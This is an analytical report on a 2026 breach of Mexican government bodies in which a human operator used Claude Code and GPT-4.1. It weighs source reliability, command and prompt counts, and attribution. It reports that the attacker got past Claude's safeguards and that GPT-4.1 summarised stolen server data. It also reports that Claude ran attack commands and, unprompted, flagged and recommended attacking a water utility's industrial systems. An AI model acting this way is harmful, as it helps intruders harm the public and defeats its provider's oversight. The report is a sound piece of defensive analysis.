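Paganini described GPT-4.1 as an analyst on 1 March, days after Bloomberg's story. Paganini and ThaiCERT both mention ten agencies and a financial institution, as Gambit's press release did, so they probably relied on Gambit's own announcements. This suggests that Gambit did not first think of ChatGPT as an adviser and then correct itself in April. The adviser version seems to come from Bloomberg's reporting on Gambit's findings. Security Boulevard credits Bloomberg for it, and VentureBeat and Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* give much the same account, so the four articles amount to one source.

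SOCRadar's and Dragos's descriptions are compatible. Together they describe a program that sends technical data to a model, which returns text in a fixed structure and in the operator's language. OpenAI's statement in May that the attacker used GPT-4.1 in parallel to analyse and summarise data also supports this account.

The February version is partly compatible with this account. Two of the three subjects the hacker reportedly asked ChatGPT about were how to move through a network and which credentials particular systems required. According to Simpson, the server reports covered almost the same topics. Bloomberg may therefore have described the reports' contents in a way that made them sound like answers in a chat window.

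Bloomberg's explanation of why the operator used ChatGPT doesn't fit, since occasional requests for help would not produce thousands of reports. The third subject, how likely the operation was to be detected, also sounds more like a question about the whole campaign than a finding about one machine. The operator may have both run the program for bulk analysis and occasionally asked an OpenAI model for advice. SOCRadar says the operator asked for explanations of unfamiliar systems and received technical guidance, but it doesn't say which model gave it.

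Unit 42 writes that attackers used Claude and GPT-4.1 to "troubleshoot issues", which is closer to the February description. But that sentence covers both Gambit's report and another company's report on a later operation, so it is hard to tell how much of it applies to this breach. The bulk analysis is much better documented than the occasional advice, which is plausible but has little evidence beyond Bloomberg's story.

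### What OpenAI said about refusals

OpenAI told Bloomberg in February that it had identified attempts by the hacker to use its models in ways that broke its usage policies. According to the version of the story in Claims Journal, OpenAI added that its tools had refused to comply, and Engadget repeated this. The claim about refusals comes from a paraphrase, as Bloomberg's direct quotes from OpenAI's email mention only that it had banned accounts and appreciated Gambit's outreach.

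That claim is misleading on its own. Gambit's count of 2,597 reports and OpenAI's statement in May both show that the attacker got something useful from OpenAI.

Both statements could still be accurate if "these attempts" meant only the requests that OpenAI had recognised as violations. GPT-4.1 might have refused openly malicious requests while answering thousands that asked it to summarise a server's setup. Administrators and security staff ask for such summaries for legitimate reasons, and the text alone may not show that the data is stolen. OpenAI may also not have found all of the operator's activity by February.

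The February statement is not a good description of what happened under either explanation. Live Science writes that the use of the reports violated both companies' terms, which seems right because the data came from hacked government servers. If so, OpenAI's models refused some requests that violated its terms and assisted with many others. OpenAI did not say in the statement, as reported, how many requests its models refused, so the refusals can't be compared with the 2,597 reports.

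### Why the operator used two systems

Bloomberg's February story comes closest to documenting why the hacker used ChatGPT. It says the hacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems or when more information was needed. That would explain occasional questions, but not a program built to process data from hundreds of servers. SOCRadar's and Hackread's summaries of Gambit's technical report don't quote the hacker on the choice.

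The program's design shows that part of its purpose was to get through a lot of data quickly. That explains why the operator automated the analysis, but not why the operator used another company's model, since Anthropic also offers its models through an API.

Claude refused some of the attackers' requests, but that probably isn't why they used ChatGPT to summarise server data, since Claude was already reading similar material during the break-ins. VentureBeat writes that the attackers went to ChatGPT when Claude "hit a wall", which a reader might take to mean that Claude had refused.

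In its May digest, Check Point Research makes the general claim that more advanced attackers combine tools "pragmatically". It discusses the phishing service EvilTokens in more detail, and concludes from its design that its makers assigned tasks to models according to cost, ability and how closely the provider was likely to be watching. Check Point does not attribute those motives to the Mexican operator, and there is no public evidence that price or monitoring influenced the choice of GPT-4.1.

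The operator may have had a more ordinary reason, such as already having an OpenAI account or being used to OpenAI's models. Claude wrote the program, so it may even have suggested GPT-4.1, and the operator may simply have accepted. These are also guesses. The conversations in which Claude wrote that part of the program would probably show the reason, if Gambit recovered them.

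## How much did the human operator do?

The operator seems to have directed the attack throughout, and broke into several of the victims by hand. Claude Code chose and ran most of the individual commands. The main evidence is Gambit's counts of the recovered logs and Trend Micro's reading of some of the operator's conversations with Claude.

### What the counts suggest

Gambit counted 1,088 prompts, 5,317 AI-executed commands and 34 sessions. Check Point Research's digest gave all three figures, but the Check Point blog post introducing it gave only the commands, and a later Check Point post gave only the commands and sessions. The prompts are the most direct record of a person's involvement, so leaving them out makes the operation look much more automatic than it was.

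| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per prompt | 5,317 ÷ 1,088 | 4.9 |
| Prompts per session | 1,088 ÷ 34 | 32 |
| Commands per session | 5,317 ÷ 34 | 156 |
| Prompts per day, over seven weeks | 1,088 ÷ 49 | 22 |

The operator wrote 32 prompts per session, whereas an attack that ran by itself would need only about one, to start it. A typical session was a long exchange in which Claude usually did a short piece of work after each prompt, and then the operator wrote another. People who use coding agents for ordinary programming often work in much the same way.

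The operator still got a lot done for the effort. If each prompt took five minutes, including reading Claude's results, the 1,088 prompts would have taken about 91 hours, or 13 hours a week for seven weeks. Five minutes is a guess, and the total leaves out everything the operator did outside Claude Code. But even at ten minutes per prompt, the prompting would have taken about 26 hours a week, which is a part-time job for one person.

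### What the counts miss

The total of 5,317 commands is a poor measure of how much work Claude's commands did or how much damage they caused. One command might list the files in a folder, while another copies a whole database or starts a program that contacts hundreds of machines. Each counts once, even if it fails.

Prompts vary just as much, and may be anything from a detailed plan to an instruction to carry on. Some probably led to no commands, since Claude refused or questioned certain requests. The operator also gave Claude standing written guidance, which influenced later sessions without adding to the number of prompts. And if Claude Code asked for permission before running a command, as it can, Gambit may not have counted the operator's approval as a prompt. So the number of prompts could understate how closely the operator was involved.

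The averages could also understate Claude's autonomy by hiding long stretches in which it worked alone. If 1,000 of the prompts had led to two commands each, the other 88 would have led to about 38 each, and the average would still be 4.9. A run of 38 commands might last for hours if some were slow, and the operator could have been asleep. The longest runs between prompts, with their times, would be much better evidence of autonomy than the averages.

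Gambit could count only the prompts and commands in the logs it recovered, and it is unclear whether those logs include the conversations that Trend Micro found. If they don't, the true totals are higher, though the ratio of commands to prompts might be similar. By definition, the 5,317 excludes any commands that the operator typed without Claude.

### What the 75% figure covers

Gambit's other widely quoted figure is that AI accounted for about 75% of remote command execution (making a computer somewhere else carry out an instruction). This does not mean that AI did 75% of the attack.

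The figure counts only remote commands, so it leaves out most of what a person would do in such a campaign, such as choosing victims, writing prompts, renting servers, reading reports and deciding which data to keep. It also doesn't show who decided on the commands. If the operator told Claude exactly what to do on a server and Claude did it, those commands would still count towards the AI's share.

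The summaries also differ slightly on what counts as AI work. VPN Central reported that Claude Code generated and ran the commands. Expert Insights attributes them to "AI-assisted workflows", which could include commands that Claude wrote and the operator ran. VPN Central's version gives Claude a larger role, though the percentage is the same.

About one remote command in four did not come from AI, which is a substantial share for an operation that Check Point says the AI "ran". If the 5,317 commands were the other 75%, there would have been about 7,100 remote commands in total, and roughly 1,800 would have come from the operator or from ordinary hacking software. That number is only a rough indication, because the two figures probably don't cover the same set of commands. Claude Code also runs commands on its user's own computer, for example to save a script or read its notes.

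### The conversations Trend Micro read

The counts can't show what the operator did between prompts. Trend Micro's May 2026 study is more helpful because its researchers could see what the operator and Claude wrote to each other.

Trend Micro had been tracking a campaign in Latin America since late 2025 under its own label, SHADOW-AETHER-040. The attacker mainly targeted governments, but also attacked financial, aviation and retail companies. Poor security settings had exposed the conversations, which were on a server the attacker used to control hacked machines.

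Trend Micro first linked the campaign to the one Gambit described because details in a press report matched what it had seen. The technical traces it compared later are much stronger evidence, since two attackers could behave alike but would be unlikely to leave the same traces.

Trend Micro found that the operator "didn't fully delegate operations to the AI agent". The operator mostly used Claude as an assistant for particular tasks, watched what it did, and interrupted and corrected it when it went in the wrong direction. The operator also organised the work around the agent, for example by connecting it to outside security databases.

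Trend Micro's summary at the top of the same study says that AI agents were "executing attacks from initial access to data exfiltration". This is compatible with the statement above, because an agent can take part in every stage of an attack without being in charge of any of them. But someone who read only the summary would probably think that the operator had little to do.

The conversations cover only nine days of a seven-week campaign, and the operator may have watched Claude less closely later, after seeing what it could do. An interruption shows only that the operator was watching at that moment. If Claude went off course and nobody noticed, the log would look the same as if the operator had approved. Trend Micro doesn't say how many interruptions there were, so it is hard to tell whether they were constant or occasional.

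Even so, Trend Micro's account is the best public evidence on the question. Most other accounts rely on inferences from totals or from Gambit's description, while Trend Micro saw the operator's own words. Trend Micro also had no obvious reason to play down the AI's part, because it sells security software and a more autonomous attacker would have made a more alarming story.

### Break-ins by hand

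Cybersecurity Dive reports Gambit's finding that the operator broke into several victims' networks manually, but also says that AI tools did the vast majority of the technical work. Both can be true because breaking into a network may take only a few commands, while exploring it and copying its data can take thousands. Manual break-ins would barely change the 75% figure, even though the rest of the attack on those victims depended on them.

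Trend Micro's account of the usual sequence supports this. Ordinary scanning software searched the victims' public servers for weaknesses, and once the operator had a way in, they told Claude to extend it. Trend Micro also found that Claude wrote attack scripts based on the scanners' results, so it did help with some of the break-ins. The manual and AI work therefore probably overlapped, and even when the operator broke in "by hand", they may have asked Claude for advice first.

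The operator got into several government networks without an agent, so they were not a complete beginner, whatever they knew about water systems. This makes the breach a weaker example of AI giving a novice the abilities of an expert, and a better one of AI letting a reasonably capable attacker do far more than one person normally could. The victims' defences may have been so poor that breaking in took little skill, but the operator still had to know what to look for.

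The answer also depends on how many people were involved, and Gambit did not conclude until April that there was only one operator. If there were several, they could have done a lot of manual work that left no trace in Claude's logs, and the logged prompts and commands would represent a smaller part of the human effort.

### Who decided what

Asking who made the decisions that shaped the attack is a better test of the operator's role than counting commands. The sources are fairly clear about some of those decisions.

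| Decision | Who made it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| To collect government identities | Operator | Claims Journal |
| Which organisations to attack | Operator, who also asked Claude where else identities might be stored | Claims Journal |
| To have Claude survey the water utility's office network | Operator | Dragos |
| To treat the link to the utility's industrial equipment as valuable | Claude, unprompted | Dragos |
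| To try to log in there | Claude recommended it; unclear whether the operator approved | SecurityWeek, Dragos |
| Which tax authority servers to attack next | GPT-4.1 made recommendations; the operator probably chose | ThePrint |
| Which command to run next | Usually Claude, unless the operator stepped in | Trend Micro |
| To stop or redirect Claude | Operator | Trend Micro |

The operator set the aims and Claude mostly worked out how to achieve them, but some of Claude's choices were significant. Picking out one server among many as worth attacking is a judgement that an experienced member of a hacking team would make, and in Monterrey it briefly turned a data theft into an attempt on a water system.

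One could reasonably object to crediting the operator with every decision that involved a person. If the operator simply did what the server reports recommended, then the models made the decisions and the operator carried them out, in control only in the sense that they could have refused. The same applies to the operator's questions to Claude about where to find more identities.

The best evidence of how much the operator did is the interruptions that Trend Micro saw. An operator who stopped Claude and redirected it had their own view of how the attack should go. The operator probably also chose which server reports to act on. This doesn't show that the operator chose well or thought hard about it. On an unfamiliar system, they may often have had no better idea than Claude's.

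### "Autonomous", "orchestrated" or "assistant"?

Check Point Research's digest calls the attacks both "AI-orchestrated" and autonomous, and calls Claude Code an assistant.

Trend Micro also calls Claude an assistant. The word correctly implies that a human was in charge, but it also suggests that Claude only gave advice or did minor jobs, when it ran thousands of commands on the victims' machines. TechNadu's *Claude Code Weaponized in Mexican Government Cyberattack, Exposing Roughly 195 Million Identities* quotes an early statement in which Gambit said that AI "functioned as the operational team". That describes the amount of work more accurately, and it is compatible with human control, because a team can do nearly all the work and still take orders.

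"Orchestrated" is harder to judge because writers use it for very different setups. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, on the suspected Chinese operation of 2025, uses it fairly precisely, for an attack in which software around Claude tracked progress, moved the attack from one phase to the next and combined the results of many sessions. Unit 42 uses the word more loosely, for attackers in Latin America who relied on commercial models partly to write new scripts when their own attempts failed.

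Software only partly orchestrated the Mexican breach, in Anthropic's sense of the word. Claude kept notes on each victim, and the program that sent data to GPT-4.1 combined information about the tax authority's servers. But the operator seems to have moved the attack from one phase to the next, since they most likely decided what each new session was for. Calling the breach "AI-orchestrated" therefore credits the models with coordination that came largely from a person.

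The case for "autonomous" is the weakest. Check Point makes it most strongly in its later post, which says the AI ran the operation "with minimal human direction between steps". This is true if a step is a single command, since Claude ran about five commands per prompt. But if a step is a stage of the attack, such as moving from one server to another, the operator gave a lot of direction, with an average of 32 prompts per session.

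Gambit has since investigated a campaign that it does call autonomous. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, by its director of threat intelligence (Sela, 2026), describes an operator who used three AI agents against hundreds of online shops, "almost entirely unattended". One agent received a target and an objective, then worked for hours until it succeeded, ran out of time or someone stopped it. The operator typed 1,951 prompts into another agent, which coordinated the campaign. That is more than in the Mexican breach, but they were spread over 260 sessions, or about 7.5 per session. Sela reports only a few prompts per target, whereas the operator in the Mexican breach averaged about 120 for each of the nine victims.

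The comparison is rough. A government network is usually much larger than an online shop's, so it would need more instructions in any case, and the two operators used different software that may divide work into sessions differently. The 7.5 also covers only one of the three agents, so it probably overstates how much direction the retail campaign needed as a whole. The gap is still wide enough to be informative. In the retail campaign, a person could name a target and leave an agent to find a way in, while the operator in the Mexican breach kept writing prompts as the work went on.

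Dragos uses "autonomously" more narrowly, which fits the evidence better. It writes that Claude supplied knowledge of industrial systems "autonomously", but also that it does not see autonomous AI attacks on such systems in practice. Claude did particular things without being asked, within an operation that a person was running. "Human-directed", Gambit's own term in its technical report, is the most accurate short description of the breach. The main doubt is about the last few weeks. Trend Micro's conversations don't cover them, and the averages can't rule out long periods of unattended work during that time.

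## How strong is the evidence, and what is disputed?

The evidence that someone used Claude to break into Mexican government networks is strong. Several companies have examined the attacker's files, and Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that the attacker used their models. The evidence for the size of the theft is much weaker, because nearly all the figures come from Gambit and outsiders can't check them. The tax authority, the electoral institute and the state of Jalisco dispute that anyone breached their systems.

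### Who has seen the evidence

Gambit, Trend Micro and Dragos all worked from files that the attacker left behind. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) describes another examination, of files and Spanish-language conversations with Claude found on one of the attacker's servers. The table lists the sources roughly by how close they were to the evidence.

| Source | What it had | How independent it was of Gambit |
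|---|---|---|
| Gambit | The operator's files and logs | Not applicable |
| Trend Micro | An exposed server, with conversations covering nine days | Made its own discovery, then matched its attacker to Gambit's |
| Oasis Security | Files and conversations from one server | Did its own analysis, but published after Gambit's first reports |
| Dragos | More than 350 files on the water utility intrusion | Worked at Gambit's request |
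| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own account records | Responded to Gambit's findings |
| Bloomberg | Interviews, and a transcript that Gambit supplied | Relied on Gambit for the evidence, but questioned the other parties |
| SOCRadar, Hackread and Check Point | Gambit's publications | Not independent |

Trend Micro provides the best check on Gambit because it came across the attacker in a separate investigation. Oasis Security adds less because it may well have read the same conversations as Trend Micro. The server Oasis examined is one of five that Trend Micro lists as used by the attacker, and both companies date the first activity to 27 December. If so, Oasis helps to check Gambit's interpretation but doesn't provide new evidence of what happened.

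Dragos depended on Gambit for its material, so it would have had trouble noticing anything Gambit had missed or left out. But it did reach its own conclusions. It judged that the attacker's tools were not particularly sophisticated, which was not good publicity for Gambit, the company that had invited it.

All these companies relied on files from the attacker's side, which someone could in principle have faked. The AI companies' statements make that very unlikely. Both investigated and then banned accounts, so the requests came from real accounts, and neither company had anything to gain from saying so. According to Claims Journal, Anthropic even told Bloomberg that the hacker had eventually got past Claude's safeguards, which would be embarrassing to confirm without good reason.

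Anthropic could probably settle several open questions. Its computers must have received at least some of what the victims' machines returned to Claude Code. If the company kept those exchanges, it could check Gambit's count of commands and say which organisations they affected, but its statement to Bloomberg, as reported, did neither.

There is less evidence for GPT-4.1's role than for Claude's. Oasis describes only Claude, and Trend Micro doesn't mention an OpenAI model. Apart from Gambit and Dragos, the main support is OpenAI's May statement about the attacker's use of GPT-4.1. The statement is good evidence for the basic division of labour, but it doesn't confirm that there were 2,597 reports or that the operator used them to set Claude's next tasks.

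Articles further from the files are less reliable on details. SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation* cites Cybernews for Gambit's findings and credits Claude with identifying 20 security flaws. Claims Journal reports only that the attacker exploited at least 20, which leaves open who or what found them. Rankiteo's *Monterrey Water Utility and Civil Registry of Mexico* uses the same headline as SC Media and also credits Claude, so a reader could mistake the two articles for independent confirmation.

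### Gambit's commercial interest

Gambit had a lot to gain from attention. It announced its findings on Mexico together with its public launch and $61 million in funding from Spark Capital, Kleiner Perkins and Cyberstarts. The company was founded in 2024, according to Security Boulevard, so few potential customers would have heard of it. A discovery involving a national tax authority and two famous AI products was likely to get their attention.

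This is a reason to be careful with the numbers and descriptions that only Gambit can support, such as the record totals, the 75% figure and Simpson's claim that the server reports contained "ready-to-execute plans". It is a poor reason to doubt that the breach happened, given what Trend Micro and the AI companies have said.

Gambit's later conduct supports its credibility. Its April report listed fewer victims than its press release had, and a company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to lower the number. Gambit also published technical traces that competitors could check, and Trend Micro did check them.

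The other security companies also sell protection against attacks, so they benefit when attackers look dangerous. Their agreement on how alarming the case is is therefore weaker evidence than their agreement on dates and victims. The Mexican bodies have a reason to play down any breach, since admitting one would be embarrassing and might expose them to legal claims.

### What the Mexican bodies said

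When Bloomberg first contacted the bodies, only the electoral institute and Jalisco disputed Gambit's findings, according to Claims Journal. Claims Journal paraphrases both replies, so their exact wording is uncertain. Mexico's national digital agency said that cybersecurity was a priority but didn't comment on the breaches. The tax authority, the governments of the State of Mexico, Michoacán and Tamaulipas, the Mexico City civil registry and the Monterrey water utility gave no immediate comment.

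The tax authority later told Bloomberg that it had found no sign of a breach, ThePrint reported. It seems to be the only one of the three to change its public position, from silence to a denial. Its denial is also the hardest to reconcile with the evidence, because Gambit describes data from 305 of the authority's internal servers, and Oasis found files on the attacker's server that it thought might come from inside a tax administration.

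The tax authority's earlier denial is easy to confuse with this one, but it concerned a different allegation. Mexico Business News' *SAT Denies Claims of Data Breach* (2025) appeared on 30 December, three days after the recovered conversations begin. Responding to reports that someone was selling 120,000 digital tax receipts, the authority denied a breach of its mobile invoicing app, citing a technical analysis. That analysis covered only the app, so the denial could be correct even if everything Gambit says is true.

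The electoral institute told Bloomberg that it had identified no breaches or unauthorised access in recent months and had strengthened its cybersecurity. It took much the same position in December 2025, when it responded to an unrelated claim that a group called Sc0rp10n was selling access to its network. Particle.news' *INE Denies New Hack After Claims Sc0rp10n Is Selling Internal Access* reports that the institute acknowledged one earlier intrusion, which it said it had contained, and that engineers were checking its network for hidden ways in.

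The institute was therefore already looking for intruders at about the time the operator is supposed to have arrived, which gives its denial some weight. But Gambit reports that the operator copied only 13,800 of the institute's records, a theft small enough to overlook. The operator may also have reached voter data through another agency's system. Both accounts could then be true, since the operator could have taken the records without entering the institute's own network.

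Jalisco's government denied that its systems had been breached and said only federal networks were affected. That is hard to reconcile with the replies of the tax authority and the electoral institute, both national bodies. It is unclear how a state government would have known what happened on federal networks, so it may have been repeating what it had heard. Rankiteo describes Jalisco's reply as acknowledging an intrusion, which goes further than Claims Journal's version.

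Jalisco and Gambit can't both be right unless Gambit misidentified whose systems the operator entered. Gambit reports stolen patient records, stolen records of domestic violence victims and malicious software across 20 state agencies, which is a lot to get wrong. But Oasis doesn't name Jalisco among the affected places, which include Mexico City, Michoacán and Tamaulipas, so it doesn't help confirm this part of Gambit's account.

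None of the reported replies came with a forensic report that outsiders could check. Finding no sign of a breach also doesn't prove there was none, because an organisation can find only what its systems recorded. Claims Journal reports that the operator's early instructions to Claude included deleting logs and command history. Claude objected, but the request shows that the operator wanted to leave as little trace as possible.

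Mexican authorities have also denied breaches before. According to the security company CloudSEK, the state of Oaxaca denied in 2024 that a hacker had stolen data from its police. The hacker then put an image on the state's official website, where it stayed for hours. This proved only that the hacker could get into the website, but it made the denial much less believable.

In October 2026 Mexico's anti-corruption ministry found failures in how the tax authority and two other federal bodies protected personal data, according to El Imparcial's *IMSS, SAT y SHF* (2026). That finding doesn't confirm Gambit's account, since an agency can mishandle personal data without being hacked.

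### How many organisations?

The published counts range from six to twelve, but most of the difference probably comes from what each source was counting.

| Count | Source | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nine government bodies | Gambit's first post and April report; SOCRadar | Gambit's most considered figure |
| Ten agencies and a financial institution | Gambit's press release; Paganini | An early list that Gambit later revised |
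| Ten agencies, including a financial institution | ThaiCERT | A retelling that merged the two numbers |
| Eleven organisations and a water utility | Dragos's download page | Probably ten plus one, with the utility counted twice |
| Six government entities | Trend Micro | Covers only 27 December to 4 January |

The best count of government bodies in the breach is nine. Bloomberg named eight of them in February, and SOCRadar's list contains the same eight plus Mexico City's health department.

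Gambit may have left the financial institution out of its April report because that report was about government infrastructure. If so, Gambit could still believe that the operator broke into the institution. Trend Micro reports that the same attacker targeted financial companies, which makes this more plausible. The report's focus on government wouldn't explain why the number of government bodies also fell from ten to nine. Gambit may have merged two entries or decided that the evidence for one was too weak.

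Jalisco is counted as one of the nine organisations. Counting its 20 affected agencies separately would give a total of 28 for the same attack, so the number of organisations is a poor measure of how serious the breach was.

### How many records?

The 195 million taxpayer records can't represent 195 million living Mexicans, because the country has only about 130 million people. The total might include companies, people who have died, duplicates, or several entries for the same taxpayer. Gambit's first post, as quoted by Live Science, refers to "195 million identities", but "records" is safer because "identities" suggests that each record belongs to a different person.

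The same problem is more obvious in the civil registry figure. Mexico City has around nine million residents, so 220 million civil records would be about 24 per resident. Registries keep old entries, and one person can appear in the records of their own birth, their marriage and their children's births. Even so, 220 million seems high for a count of documents. The figure may be a count of database rows, and one birth certificate could take up several.

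The 150 gigabytes is the amount of storage the stolen data took up. The six largest entries with exact or approximate totals in SOCRadar's summary add up to about 488 million records. If the operator copied all of them, 150 gigabytes would allow roughly 300 characters per record, enough for a name, an address, an identity number and a few other details, but not for scanned certificates or full tax histories. Compression would leave room for more text.

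The figures are compatible if most of the records were short database entries, or if the operator could look up some records but never copied them. The second explanation is possible for part of the tax data, because the operator had a tool for looking up taxpayers in live databases. For the people affected, the difference between looking up and copying matters less than it might seem, because an attacker who can look someone up doesn't need to keep a copy.

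Oasis also reports about 150 gigabytes of data, but Gambit had published that figure more than a month earlier and is the only company known to have measured the data. Unless Oasis made its own measurement, it is repeating Gambit's figure.

### The June report of 405 million records

e-consulta's *Hackean 9 dependencias mexicanas y roban 405 millones de registros, reportan* (2026), published on 6 June, reports that hackers stole 405 million records from nine Mexican agencies. It would be easy to take this for an update on the same breach. The number of agencies is identical, and Gambit's taxpayer and civil records add up to a similar total of 415 million.

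e-consulta lists the victims as a public health service (IMSS Bienestar), a federal lender (Fonacot), the government's online login system (Llave MX), the national university (UNAM) and the tax authority. Only the tax authority is also on Gambit's list, so e-consulta's report most likely concerns another breach, or several. Its total shouldn't be added to Gambit's or treated as a correction.

TV Azteca reported another large leak, in which criminals published 2.3 terabytes of data on about 36 million people. That is about 15 times the volume Gambit reported, and the affected bodies again included the tax authority and IMSS Bienestar.

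These leaks make the stolen data weaker evidence of a new break-in, since someone holding Mexican tax records in early 2026 could have got them from an earlier theft. The conversations and command logs are much better evidence because they show the operator working on the victims' machines at particular times.

### Who was the attacker, and what did they want?

Gambit concluded in April that there was a single operator, and Oasis also refers to a single attacker. Oasis published four days before Gambit's technical report, so it didn't take the idea from that report, but Gambit's February press release had already mentioned an individual. Trend Micro is more cautious and describes a Spanish-speaking "individual or group".

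Trend Micro seems right to be cautious about whether there was a single operator. Logs show what someone typed, but they don't identify the person, because several people can share an account and one person can use several accounts. A consistent writing style or regular working hours might point to one person, but neither Trend Micro nor Oasis presents that kind of analysis. One person could have handled the prompting in the time available, so a single operator is plausible. It is also the simplest explanation of what these companies found, but it hasn't been established.

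The attacker wrote to Claude in Spanish, which suggests a Spanish speaker but says little about where they live, since they could be in any of about 20 Spanish-speaking countries or elsewhere. The choice of targets makes a Mexican connection more likely. But Trend Micro saw the same attacker go after organisations in several Latin American countries, so Mexico may have been only the most productive target.

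The motive is still uncertain. The strongest evidence for fraud is the tool for forging tax certificates, which could help someone impersonate taxpayers or sell false documents. Supplier bids from the water utility could help someone cheat in public contracts. But neither Trend Micro nor Oasis reports a sale or a ransom demand. The operator may have planned to make money later, or Gambit may have disclosed the breach before the operator had the chance.

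Espionage is also hard to rule out completely, since a foreign government could use the same identities, though Gambit's researchers didn't believe one was involved. The operator kept asking Claude where else to find data, which fits an opportunist better than an intelligence service with a list of requirements, but this is only one detail.

### Was "Operation Escaneo" the same attacker?

CloudSEK is the only one of these companies to name an attacker, but the campaign it described may or may not be the one behind the government breach. In early 2026 it found a publicly accessible folder on a server, containing tools and stolen data from attacks on governments, utilities and companies, mostly in Mexico but also in Ecuador and Portugal. CloudSEK calls this campaign Operation Escaneo and attributes it with medium confidence to MexicanMafia, also known as PanchoVilla, which claimed a series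 of attacks on Mexican institutions in 2024.

CloudSEK doesn't say that MexicanMafia carried out the breach Gambit described, and notes that nobody had attributed it to the group. It says with high confidence only that the attacker it studied was "following the same footsteps". Such a resemblance could come from imitation or from two attackers wanting similar data.

The two campaigns may be more closely connected than CloudSEK suggests. The server CloudSEK examined is also one of five that Trend Micro lists for its attacker, whom it considers the same as Gambit's. The shared server is better evidence of a connection than the similar tools, because Trend Micro found that a Portuguese-speaking attacker in Brazil, whom it considers separate, had many of the same tools.

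The link to MexicanMafia is weaker. CloudSEK's history of the group describes people who sought attention and sold data openly, often for $2,000 or less, but the operator in the breach isn't known to have boasted about it or offered anything for sale. A shared interest in the tax authority and Mexico City's government is also weak evidence, since almost anyone stealing Mexican data would want to get into both.

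Attributing the breach to the group CloudSEK named for Operation Escaneo also depends on two uncertain claims, so it is less likely to be right than either claim alone. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that CloudSEK named the right group and a 60% chance that the same attacker carried out the breach. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 36%. "Medium confidence" about who ran Operation Escaneo therefore shouldn't be carried over to the breach.

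In September 2026, Unit 42 described attacks on a transport organisation, government ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. It tracks the attacks as CL-CRI-1131 and treats them as the same activity as Operation Escaneo. It cites Gambit's case as an earlier example of an attacker using several AI models, but does not say the attacker was the same.

Unit 42 and CloudSEK disagree about how capable these attackers were. CloudSEK calls them well resourced and "operationally disciplined". Unit 42 saw them struggle to copy files and concluded that they lacked operational maturity, partly because they had left their own systems open to the internet. Unit 42's description is more convincing, since CloudSEK also found its evidence in a folder that the attackers had failed to protect. Unit 42's description also fits the operator in the government breach, who made the same mistake.

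Two of the servers in Unit 42's report are also on Trend Micro's list, but the dates make the link uncertain. Unit 42's timeline starts on 27 February, about two weeks after the breach ended, and continues into June. Attackers usually rent servers, and a provider can give the same address to a new customer within days. Using the same servers also doesn't prove that the attackers are the same. Unit 42 found overlapping relay servers in the Mexican campaign and a Brazilian one, but still tracks the two as separate groups.

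The server that Oasis examined could help settle the question, because Unit 42 links the same server to the attackers it describes on 27 February. If Oasis copied the files after that date, the December conversations were still on the server while those attackers were using it. The same people would then almost certainly have been behind both the conversations and the activity Unit 42 describes, and would have continued for months after Gambit exposed them. Oasis doesn't say when it copied the files.

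## Why did neither the agencies' defences nor the AI companies' safeguards stop it?

The agencies had weaknesses that ordinary security work could have fixed, and no agency is known to have noticed the operator during the breach. Claude refused some requests, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI acted against the operator's accounts before Gambit contacted them.

### The weaknesses the operator used

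According to VPN Central, Gambit's technical report recommended standard measures that would have given the operator fewer opportunities. These were installing software updates, changing passwords and keys, dividing networks into separate zones, and running monitoring software on individual machines.

Software updates would have closed some of the ways in. Gambit counted 20 attack programs aimed at 20 flaws in CVE, a public catalogue of known security flaws. Software makers usually release a fix at about the time a flaw is listed, so fixes probably existed for most of the 20. Trend Micro's list of Claude's tasks also includes attempts to use two well-known Linux flaws, for which fixes had been available since 2016 and 2022. These attempts don't prove that the machines were still vulnerable, but attackers try old flaws because many organisations never install the fixes.

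The other measures limit what an attacker can do after getting in. Portnox, which sells network access controls, describes some failures of these measures in its commentary on Gambit's report. Passwords left in configuration files gave access to cloud databases, and login details from one server worked on others. At the tax authority, the operator moved among 305 servers with little to stop them. In Jalisco, the operator gained administrative control of the system that ran the state's virtual servers, as well as 37 of its 38 database servers.

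Portnox wrote its commentary to promote its own products, but the weaknesses it describes are similar to those in Expert Insights' summary, which lists unpatched systems, poor handling of login details and poorly divided networks.

Gambit's April claim, as VPN Central reports it, was only that standard measures would have reduced the operator's freedom to act. This is consistent with its statement in a February post that no amount of spending on prevention would have made the attack impossible. Portnox goes further and says that standard controls could have addressed all the underlying vulnerabilities. That may be true of each vulnerability, but the agencies would have had to find and fix them before the attack, while the operator needed only a few that they had missed.

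### Was the attack too fast to stop?

Gambit's Eyal Sela wrote that AI had "compressed attack timelines below standard detection and response windows". According to Expert Insights, he said it had made sense of unfamiliar systems and adapted attack programs to them in hours instead of days or weeks. A working alarm is of little use if an attacker can take what they want before anyone investigates it.

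One common standard gives defenders one minute to detect an intruder, ten to investigate and 60 to remove them, or 71 minutes altogether. Security Today (2026) reports that attackers' average "breakout time", usually the time they take to get from the first machine to another, is now 29 minutes, and that some started copying data within four minutes of getting in. The average attacker was therefore already moving to another machine well within the 71 minutes, and the "hours" in Sela's claim don't look unusually fast by comparison. The two figures measure different things, though, since moving to a second machine can be much easier than working out how an unfamiliar system operates.

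The published evidence for the speed claim is mostly about particular tasks. Dragos's findings, for instance, are about how quickly Claude wrote programs and recognised the important server at the Monterrey water utility. VPN Central reports that Gambit's leaders also told Dark Reading about a case in which the AI was supposed to check some stolen login details but went on to list identities and try other ways in.

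None of this shows how long the operator took to go from first access to control of a whole network, or how that compares with the agencies' response times. Later cases make Sela's claim more plausible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes breaches that took two to three hours. In one, the attacker went from a single stolen developer login to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. But those attacks involved different attackers and different kinds of victims.

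Claude's speed may explain why nobody stopped the first thefts, but the campaign lasted seven weeks, which suggests a failure of detection. The operator had time to build the taxpayer lookup and certificate forgery tools inside the tax authority's systems. Even a slow response could have interrupted that work if the authority had noticed the intruder in the first week or two.

### Where the attack failed

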